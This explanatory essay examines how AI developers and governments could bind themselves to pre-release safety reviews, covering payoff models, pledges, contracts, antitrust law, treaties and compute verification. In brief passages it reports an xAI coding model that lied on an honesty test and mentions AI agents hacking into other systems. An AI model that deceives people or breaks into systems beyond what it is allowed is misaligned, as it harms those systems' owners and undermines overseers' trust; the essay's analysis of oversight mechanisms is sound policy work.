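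Governments have sometimes backed insurers without charging in advance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism or made it very expensive, and the United States agreed to share their future losses from terrorism. The government charges no premium for this protection, but after an attack it can recover some of the money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders.

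Developers would probably oppose a priced backstop. If a reviewed model still had a 1% chance of causing the accident, Alder would owe the government $2.4 billion even after a proper review. Officials would also need a credible estimate of a risk that private insurers say they can't price. And they would have to know whether the review was adequate. If they charged Alder the same premium either way, it would be as well protected after skipping the review as it would be under a free backstop.

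## Binding developers to one another

Developers can also commit to one another without waiting for a regulator, a court or an insurer. For a commitment to hold, Alder must lose at least as much by leaving it, on average, as the 4 it gains by skipping review. Developers would lose far less than that by leaving most of the commitments they have made so far. The table starts with the commitments that are easiest to leave.

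| Commitment | Who can enforce it | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Usually nobody, though some states can fine a company that breaks its own published framework | Criticism, and at most a small fine |
| Joint pledge | Nobody in law, though the other signatories can complain or leave too | Criticism, and perhaps the others' restraint |
| Pledge that takes effect once enough rivals sign | The same as a joint pledge, unless the signatories add a penalty | Nothing until it takes effect |
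| Contract with damages or a deposit | The other parties, through an arbitrator or a court | The agreed sum |
| Government consent order | The government body that agreed to it, usually through a court | Civil penalties or fines for contempt, and often stricter terms |

### How competition loosens a promise

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a model reached a dangerous capability, the company would add specified safeguards or pause. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

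Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

The same promise from every rival would solve the problem Kaplan raised but not the one Karnofsky raised, because any duty to pass a test creates the pressure Karnofsky described, whatever rivals do. Outside testers would help with the second problem.

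Gallagher criticises Anthropic for dropping the pause and for publishing a second, much thinner document to satisfy California's SB 53 just before the law took effect. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore stayed voluntary, and California could enforce only the vague ones in the second document. But she also concludes that the original policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to Kaplan's explanation.

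In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere.

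That is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer adopts the clause, the least careful one can lower everyone's standards. The clause could also deter developers from skipping review. If Birch could respond at once by skipping its own review, Alder would earn 8 from skipping instead of 14, so it would do better to review and earn 10. But OpenAI has to confirm what a rival did before responding, and by then the rival has a head start.

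Developers can also keep a policy but interpret it in their own favor. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, and no outside body had the authority to overrule it.

### Pledges that several developers sign

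In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter is good evidence that people inside rival companies see the same problem, but it doesn't commit any company to anything.

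In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. The second step would include common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He argued that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment research. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

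Companies could take the second step through a pledge that binds nobody until enough rivals sign. If Birch refuses, Alder isn't bound and loses nothing by signing. Alder no longer has to fear holding back alone, but it still gains by cheating once the pledge takes effect, so the pledge also needs a penalty.

The signatories must choose how many developers have to sign before the pledge takes effect. Suppose there are five developers and each is 80% likely to sign, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the pledge has a 33% chance of taking effect, and any one developer can block it. If only four must sign, the chance rises to 74%, but those four may then have to compete with a fifth that skips its reviews.

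The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest joint pledge so far. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies that signed were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally
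- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as saying it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they didn't agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could keep all four promises and still release a model before reviewing it.

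According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in early December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their board committees are due to meet by the same day. Outsiders will now be able to see whether a company is late, though embarrassment is still the only consequence.

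### Contracts and consent orders

Alder and Birch could sign a contract under which a developer that skips its review pays the other an agreed sum. At p = 0.5, the sum has to be at least 8 to deter skipping. But American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum meant to punish a breach rather than estimate the loss from it. When Alder skips, Birch's profit falls from 10 to 4, so a payment of 6 would be much easier to defend in court than one of 8. A payment of 6 deters Alder only if p is at least 0.67. Birch would have a strong reason to look for breaches, which should raise p.

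The two companies can also cancel the contract whenever both want to, perhaps because a third company has released first. The public can't object, since it isn't a party to the contract. Giving a regulator its own right to enforce the contract would prevent this. A deposit held by an independent custodian would spare a company that wins a claim from having to collect the money.

A consent order is harder to leave because a government is a party to it. It settles a case that the government has brought, or threatened to bring, against a company. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 over accusations of breaking it. A penalty of that size would deter Alder if p were at least 0.8.

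An order can also state in advance what happens if the company fails to comply. Paramount's September 2026 settlement with 12 American states allows a forced sale of parts of the business after certain failures, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). An order against Alder could similarly suspend any release that lacked a review file.

Each order binds only the company that agreed to it, so a government would need one for every developer. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) did something similar over rent-setting software, settling one after another with its maker, RealPage, and several large landlords. However, a government needs a plausible legal claim before it has anything to settle. California's suit against OpenAI could end in an order, but a developer with a clean record has no reason to accept one.

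### When two firms hold back on their own

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking AI firms would limit their own development speed without a government or contract requiring it. In their model, each firm continuously chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

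A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, moving at the speed of safety research, g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing worth as much to the firms as the actual risk does. They find two cutoffs, shown here for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values in one of their illustrations.

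| Effective hazard | With these values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is stable, and lasting restraint is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable, and racing is not |

When the risk is low, both firms keep racing because they earn more than they would by pacing. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth from racing. If the risk is below that cutoff, a firm tied with its rival can earn more by racing than it would if both paced, whatever the rival does.

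"Low" here refers only to the firms' own profits, since the model leaves out harm to everyone else. With these values and a constant hazard, firms still race when the chance of disaster is just under 39% over the time it takes racing firms' profits to grow 2.7-fold. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted some of the harm to others as their own.

Between the cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

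The shared danger here depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer until the rival catches up. The danger therefore doesn't cancel out as it does in Tan's model.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can race in secret. If rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L, a firm can race for that long before its rival responds, building a lead of L × (1 − g). Between the cutoffs, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same values, with their discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety.

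| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable | If one unit of time is a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | About 1 month |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | About 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | About 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | About 7 months |

These are illustrations, since nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real developers. But they suggest that a few months of secrecy can determine whether restraint lasts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as one way to shorten the lag, and regular reviews of internal models should help too. The model has only two firms and treats the speed of safety research as fixed, although developers could speed it up by spending more.

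### A fund that racing developers pay for

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes speeding up alignment research by funding it with fees on deals between AI companies. A neutral matchmaker would arrange deals in which the companies share computing power, data or research results, and would charge a fee for each one. Because the deals would also speed up AI development, the fee should equal the extra damage Kapelko expects that to cause.

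The proposal assumes that companies join voluntarily because arranging deals themselves would cost more. It also assumes that the matchmaker can detect and exclude companies that secretly make deals without it, and that the research it funds doesn't make models more capable. Kapelko shows that a bigger fund doesn't help if the research does make models more capable.

Another weakness is that the fee in Kapelko's formula rises in proportion to the cost of a catastrophe. He expects the fee to be small compared with what companies gain from a deal, but if the cost of a catastrophe is large enough relative to the companies' value, the correct fee is more than the deal is worth and nobody joins. The fund therefore seems better suited to moderate dangers than to the worst ones.

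### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the plainest restraints, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of the reason. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

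Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers argued that its members shouldn't bid against each other on price because this would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Holland & Knight expects a court to treat companies that fund safety research together, each on its own timetable, much more favourably than companies that agree to slow development.

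An agreement on testing methods is therefore legally safer than one on release dates, because agreeing on a release date ends competition on speed. Companies that share a test still compete to pass it first. The ratings below are rough judgements, because no court has ruled on an AI safety agreement of this kind.

| Term of the agreement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share security flaws and incident reports | Low | The agencies accepted similar sharing about cyberattacks in 2014 |
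| Use the same testing methods | Fairly low | Each company still decides when to release, but the tests could shut out a rival |
| Finish the tests before release | Moderate | The tests take time, so they slow releases indirectly |
| Exchange release plans or training budgets | High | Rivals could use them to match each other's decisions |
| Set a common release date, waiting period or limit on computing power | Highest | A court may treat it as a restriction of output |

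Amodei's waiver would cover only certain safety conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill for a much narrower exemption that would cover only sharing information about threats, according to Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

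Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. In his view, they want barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", The Indian Express reported.

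Two former officials think companies can work together on safety without an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws deal with dangerous products. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver, and said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

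These positions concern different agreements, so they conflict less than they seem to. The former officials are probably right about sharing test methods and incident reports. A coordinated slowdown would be legally riskier, and even a sympathetic official couldn't protect companies from private lawsuits, as an analysis on Mondaq points out.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The accusation rests mostly on public support by the companies' leaders for Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone and object only to an agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but plaintiffs who win an antitrust case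 can recover three times their losses, so the companies have reason to be careful.

Neither the DOJ nor the FTC appears to have issued guidance on AI safety agreements by early December 2026, although the DOJ was reportedly considering it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies were still revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which date from 2000, in July. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance or a business review letter, in which the DOJ tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement.

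### Whether shared rules favour the largest developers

Large developers might support a shared rule because it slows their competitors. Max von Thun, of the campaign group Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many concerns about safety are "very genuinely held", but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable. A September report from Mozilla put the leading closed American models only about four months ahead of competitors with downloadable weights. A six-week review would use up about a third of that lead, so the leading developers have a commercial reason to want their rivals to review as well.

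The same interest would exist even if the rule were a good one, because a rule that binds only some developers puts them at a disadvantage. The better test is whether a small company can comply and whether its rivals control the standard. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people connected to a boiler-parts manufacturer used the society's safety code to make a competitor's product look unsafe. An AI company with a seat on a testing committee could use the committee's standard against a competitor in the same way.

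### A review agreement without release dates

Developers could reduce both problems by agreeing on what each must do before release and leaving the timing to each company. An agreement of this kind might have six terms:

1. Before releasing a model, each developer completes a published set of tests and gives the results and the model's hash to an independent custodian.
2. Each developer decides alone when to start testing and when to release. The agreement sets no minimum number of days, and developers don't tell each other their plans.
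3. A standards body that no developer controls chooses the tests. Any developer can join on the same terms, with a smaller deposit for smaller companies.
4. The custodian keeps the files confidential. On the day of release, it announces only whether the file is complete.
5. A developer with no file loses a deposit of $5 billion to the signatories that did their reviews. If a review seems inadequate, the developer has to extend the tests but keeps its deposit.
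6. The agreement takes effect once four of the five largest developers have signed. A developer that leaves is still bound for any model it releases in the next 12 months.

If the custodian catches 90% of missing files and wrongly reports 1% of complete ones as missing, skipping the review adds $4.45 billion to Alder's expected losses, more than the $4 billion it gains. The deposit is less than the $6 billion that Birch loses when Alder skips, so a court could more easily accept it as compensation. The last term stops Alder from leaving the agreement the day before a release.

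Some antitrust risk remains. If the tests take six weeks, a plaintiff could argue that the developers have agreed to delay their releases by six weeks. The developers could answer that anyone who tests faster may release sooner, but that freedom also gives each of them a reason to rush the tests. Legislators could require a minimum number of testing days with much less legal risk, because Section 1 covers agreements between companies, not duties imposed by law. Without such a law, the developers should ask the DOJ for a business review letter before they sign, although the letter wouldn't stop their customers from suing.

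## Binding states to one another

A country's rule can stop a foreign developer from selling an unreviewed model there, but not from releasing it elsewhere first or using it in its own country. If Alder's country has such a rule and Birch's doesn't, Alder may end up worse off than with no rule, and its government will come under pressure to repeal the rule.

A country far enough ahead in AI might be able to enforce the review alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that the United States could control frontier AI through domestic law for a while if strict chip export controls and strong security around model weights preserved its lead. Without such a lead, governments would need a treaty under which they all impose the review at the same time.

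### The terms of a treaty

A review treaty would first need a common threshold for when a model must be reviewed. If one state requires review of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and another only of those above 10^27, developers in the second state can use up to ten times as much computing power without a review. Developers also learn to train better models with the same computing power, so a joint technical committee should be able to lower the threshold without a new treaty.

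The treaty would bind governments, not developers, so each state would have to pass its own law requiring the review. A state could sign and then set a maximum fine of $1 million, which would be too small to deter developers. The treaty should therefore require each state to keep a model off the market until its review file is complete. It should also specify whether it covers models that governments build for themselves, because a state that can exempt anything it calls military could easily avoid the review.

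Each state also needs a right to inspect the other's data centres and review files. The treaty can count a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of nuclear non-proliferation, where other states can presume that a state has broken the rules if it won't cooperate.

A joint commission could hear disputes within a fixed time, such as 30 days, and send technical questions to experts neither side controls. But nobody could force a powerful state to accept the commission's decision. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and enforcing its judgments is up to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The treaty should therefore list what an injured state may do after a breach, so that the other side can't treat the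 response as a new breach.

### How later rounds can enforce the treaty

If no court can compel a state to comply, it will do so only if it expects to lose more later from a breach than it gains now. Suppose Alder's and Birch's governments each care only about their own developer's profits, and the developers face the same choice with every new generation of models. If either developer skips the review, both skip it from then on.

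Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 next round is worth 9 now. A low δ can mean that the state is impatient or that it doubts there will be a next round. A state that always reviews gets

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

A state that skips gets 14 once and 8 in every later round, or

14 + 8δ / (1 − δ).

Skipping therefore gains 4 now and loses 2 in every later round. Reviewing is at least as good when δ is 2/3 or more.

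If the other state takes k rounds to detect the breach, the offender gains 4 in each of those rounds and loses 2 in each round after that. The states can then sustain reviewing when δ^k ≥ 2/3.

| Rounds before detection (k) | Smallest δ at which reviewing holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.95 |

If a new generation arrives every six months, four rounds take two years. A state must then value profits two years away at least two-thirds as much as profits today. A government that expects to lose power within those two years may value them less.

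Permanent punishment also lets a single mistake end the treaty for good. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the treaty will probably collapse within 14 rounds even if nobody cheats. A more forgiving treaty could make the offender review for one round while the other state is free to skip, and then return both to reviewing. The offender earns 4 in that round instead of 10. Losing 6 next round deters a gain of 4 now if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as with permanent punishment.

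The offender also has a reason to accept this punishment, since by refusing it would gain 4 now but restart the punishment and lose 6 in the next round. The injured state gets 14 during the punishment, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. But this means deliberately allowing an unreviewed release under the treaty. Requiring the offender to pay 6 instead would avoid that, if the offender paid.

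The calculation also assumes that no single release can decide the race. Suppose skipping a review once gives a state a chance w of earning 14 in every later round, whatever the other does. With detection after one round, reviewing can then be sustained only if δ × (1 − w) ≥ 2/3. At w = 20%, δ must be at least 0.83. If w is a third or more, no amount of patience is enough, so a government that believes the next model has at least that chance of giving it a permanent lead won't be deterred by what happens afterwards.

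With more than two states, punishing a cheater by having all the others skip review too also hurts the states that complied. If one of five states cheats, this punishment adds four more unreviewed releases. A penalty aimed only at the offender avoids this, but each of the other states would prefer that someone else take on the burden of imposing it.

### What inspectors could verify

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check that a state used its AI chips as it declared and that it has no large undeclared stock of chips elsewhere. They describe six largely independent ways to do this, which they call layers.

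| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they ran | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much computing took place | Inspectors probably need separate, trusted computers to check the declared work |
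| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they examine need years of development, but stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres now to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

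Chips could later report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The response times would show roughly where each chip was. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, because whoever had the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run across many buildings.

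Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the computing time available with the work a data centre reports. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it must account for at least 68% of them to rule out a secret run of that size. But if ten such data centres each leave 10% unexplained, their unexplained chip-hours add up to enough for three secret runs of that size.

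Inspectors can test the reports by re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit how much data can leave a group of chips. A low limit lets the chips answer users' questions but stops them from efficiently sharing a training run with chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

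These methods all check a number against a limit, such as a cap on training compute, but inspectors would have to use judgement to decide whether a safety review was adequate. METR's criticism of Anthropic's report on automated research was a judgement call even though the company cooperated, and a hostile government would dispute every such judgement.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart use training compute as a stand-in. They think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. But they think too little is known about AI safety to work out how states would verify one. Training compute is an imperfect stand-in because developers also make models more capable after the main training run. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified test score doesn't show whether the test measured the danger that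 worried the two governments.

Inspectors could still verify that a state tested the right model. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can run only code that both sides have approved. It could run the tests without showing the model to the inspectors or the tests to the developer, and confirm that the tested files match the ones in use. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-funded government. Under a review treaty, states can therefore check the trigger, the file and the model version much more reliably than the quality of the review.

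Confidentiality makes verification slower and more expensive. Each state will fear that inspectors could steal a model or learn how to build one, and tests for bioweapon knowledge contain information that neither wants to share. Instead of allowing open access, the states can build separate data centres and vet every device, but this takes time. If secrecy rules delay detection from two rounds to four, the δ needed to sustain reviewing rises from 0.82 to 0.90.

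### Two arms-control precedents

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a good example of inspection that worked. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and each side sent inspectors to check the other's lists and watch it destroy its missiles. Inspectors could also visit listed sites at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year, and each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

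The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. When inspections end before a ban does, states have to rely on intelligence, which the accused state can reject.

Iraq showed how a state can evade inspectors who visit regularly. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material it had declared. Meanwhile, it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which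 lets inspectors visit undeclared locations in states that accept it.

An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited. Inspectors could also watch chip factories, as they watched missile plants under the missile treaty. But destroying a missile removes it for good, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights onto another computer before an inspector arrives, so inspections after release would be much less useful than a check beforehand.

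### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had agreed on much less than this by early December 2026. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

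Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely threshold was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. This reporting would help governments learn of accidents, but neither government would have to show that a developer had reviewed its model.

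On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He announced no limits on development and no duty to use the practices. Shared methods would still be useful, because a treaty can't require the same review in both countries until they agree on what a test involves.

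Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state-owned Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said at the regional summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". After returning to Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

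Bessent described one more specific result, that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or defined a major military operation.

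Officials will need technical support to turn these promises into rules. When the US and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, support from leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". Both sides of a review treaty would need such agencies because each would have to judge the other's files.

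### What a state could do about a breach

| Response | What the offender loses | What it costs the state that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Trade sanctions | Sales in many industries | Higher prices, lost exports and possible retaliation |
| Chip controls | Computing power for later models | Lost chip sales and possible retaliation |
| Reciprocal suspension | The other state's restraint | Unreviewed models at home as well as abroad |

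Reciprocal suspension means that the injured state stops requiring reviews too. It is the punishment in the repeated game, and the easiest response to justify in law, because when one party seriously breaches a two-state treaty, the other may suspend it. The injured state doesn't need allies or customs officers to carry it out. But suspension would add to the danger that led the injured state to sign. If that state is known to fear unreviewed models, the other may not believe its threat to allow them.

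Sanctions can strengthen the threat of suspension. If they lower the offender's payoff by 2 in every round after detection, on top of the 2 it loses when both skip, δ^k needs to be at least 1/2 rather than 2/3. With a four-round delay, the smallest δ falls from 0.90 to 0.84. Trade sanctions can be that large, but they also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI, and those companies then lobby to end them.

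Chip controls more precisely target the activity the treaty covers, but they take time to work because the offender keeps its existing chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, critical minerals that the United States needs, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November.

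Current US chip export controls don't deter China from skipping reviews, because they would apply even if every Chinese developer completed one. The United States could create an incentive by easing the controls for data centres that accept inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on whole countries. The United States would be giving up part of a lead it values, so it would want to be able to reverse the concession quickly.

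The threat to cut off chips also weakens as China makes its own. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence. He thought China's chip industry was probably many years behind, so the threat would still have some force for now, but a treaty designed to last decades can't depend on it.

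### Whether self-interest could support a moratorium

A moratorium would stop development instead of requiring a review. Most critics call it unrealistic because each country would gain by continuing while others paused. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purely self-interested state could still prefer to pause development of artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically important work.

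In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, while pausing is safe but slower. The result depends on the gap between the two states' capabilities, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how much harm a catastrophe would do. That harm, C, is measured on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

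In a simplified version, suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races while its rival pauses wins 80% of the time.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| **Race** | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is below 1.5, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each does best by copying the other, so a moratorium can hold if each trusts the other to pause. Above 7.5, each prefers to pause even if its rival races. Shared danger cancels out in Tan's model but not here, because a paused state may still come first and make the outcome safe.

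Roussel and colleagues call these cases Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, and they find a fourth, Subversion, when the states are unequal. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. In the simplified version, if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, mutual restraint becomes possible at a C of 0.75 instead of 1.5.

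The assumed risk is just as important. If it were 5% instead of 15%, C would have to reach 6.5 before mutual restraint became possible. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of very bad outcomes. According to the same paper, median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that what matters is how large a risk states perceive. They argue that this perception is growing, citing open letters from researchers and public polls, but these are weak evidence of what the few people who would decide think. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements. If he means that, his C is probably too low for a moratorium.

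A moratorium enforced through a limit on training compute would be easier to verify than a review treaty, since inspectors would only have to show that nobody had exceeded the limit. But it would require states to give up much more. A review treaty delays each model by weeks, so a government could accept it and still expect to win the AI race.

Opponents of a pause also cite evidence from Chinese companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a pause by one country would give China an advantage. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence the month before, with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence,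 but it is weak evidence of how China would respond to a treaty that also bound the United States.

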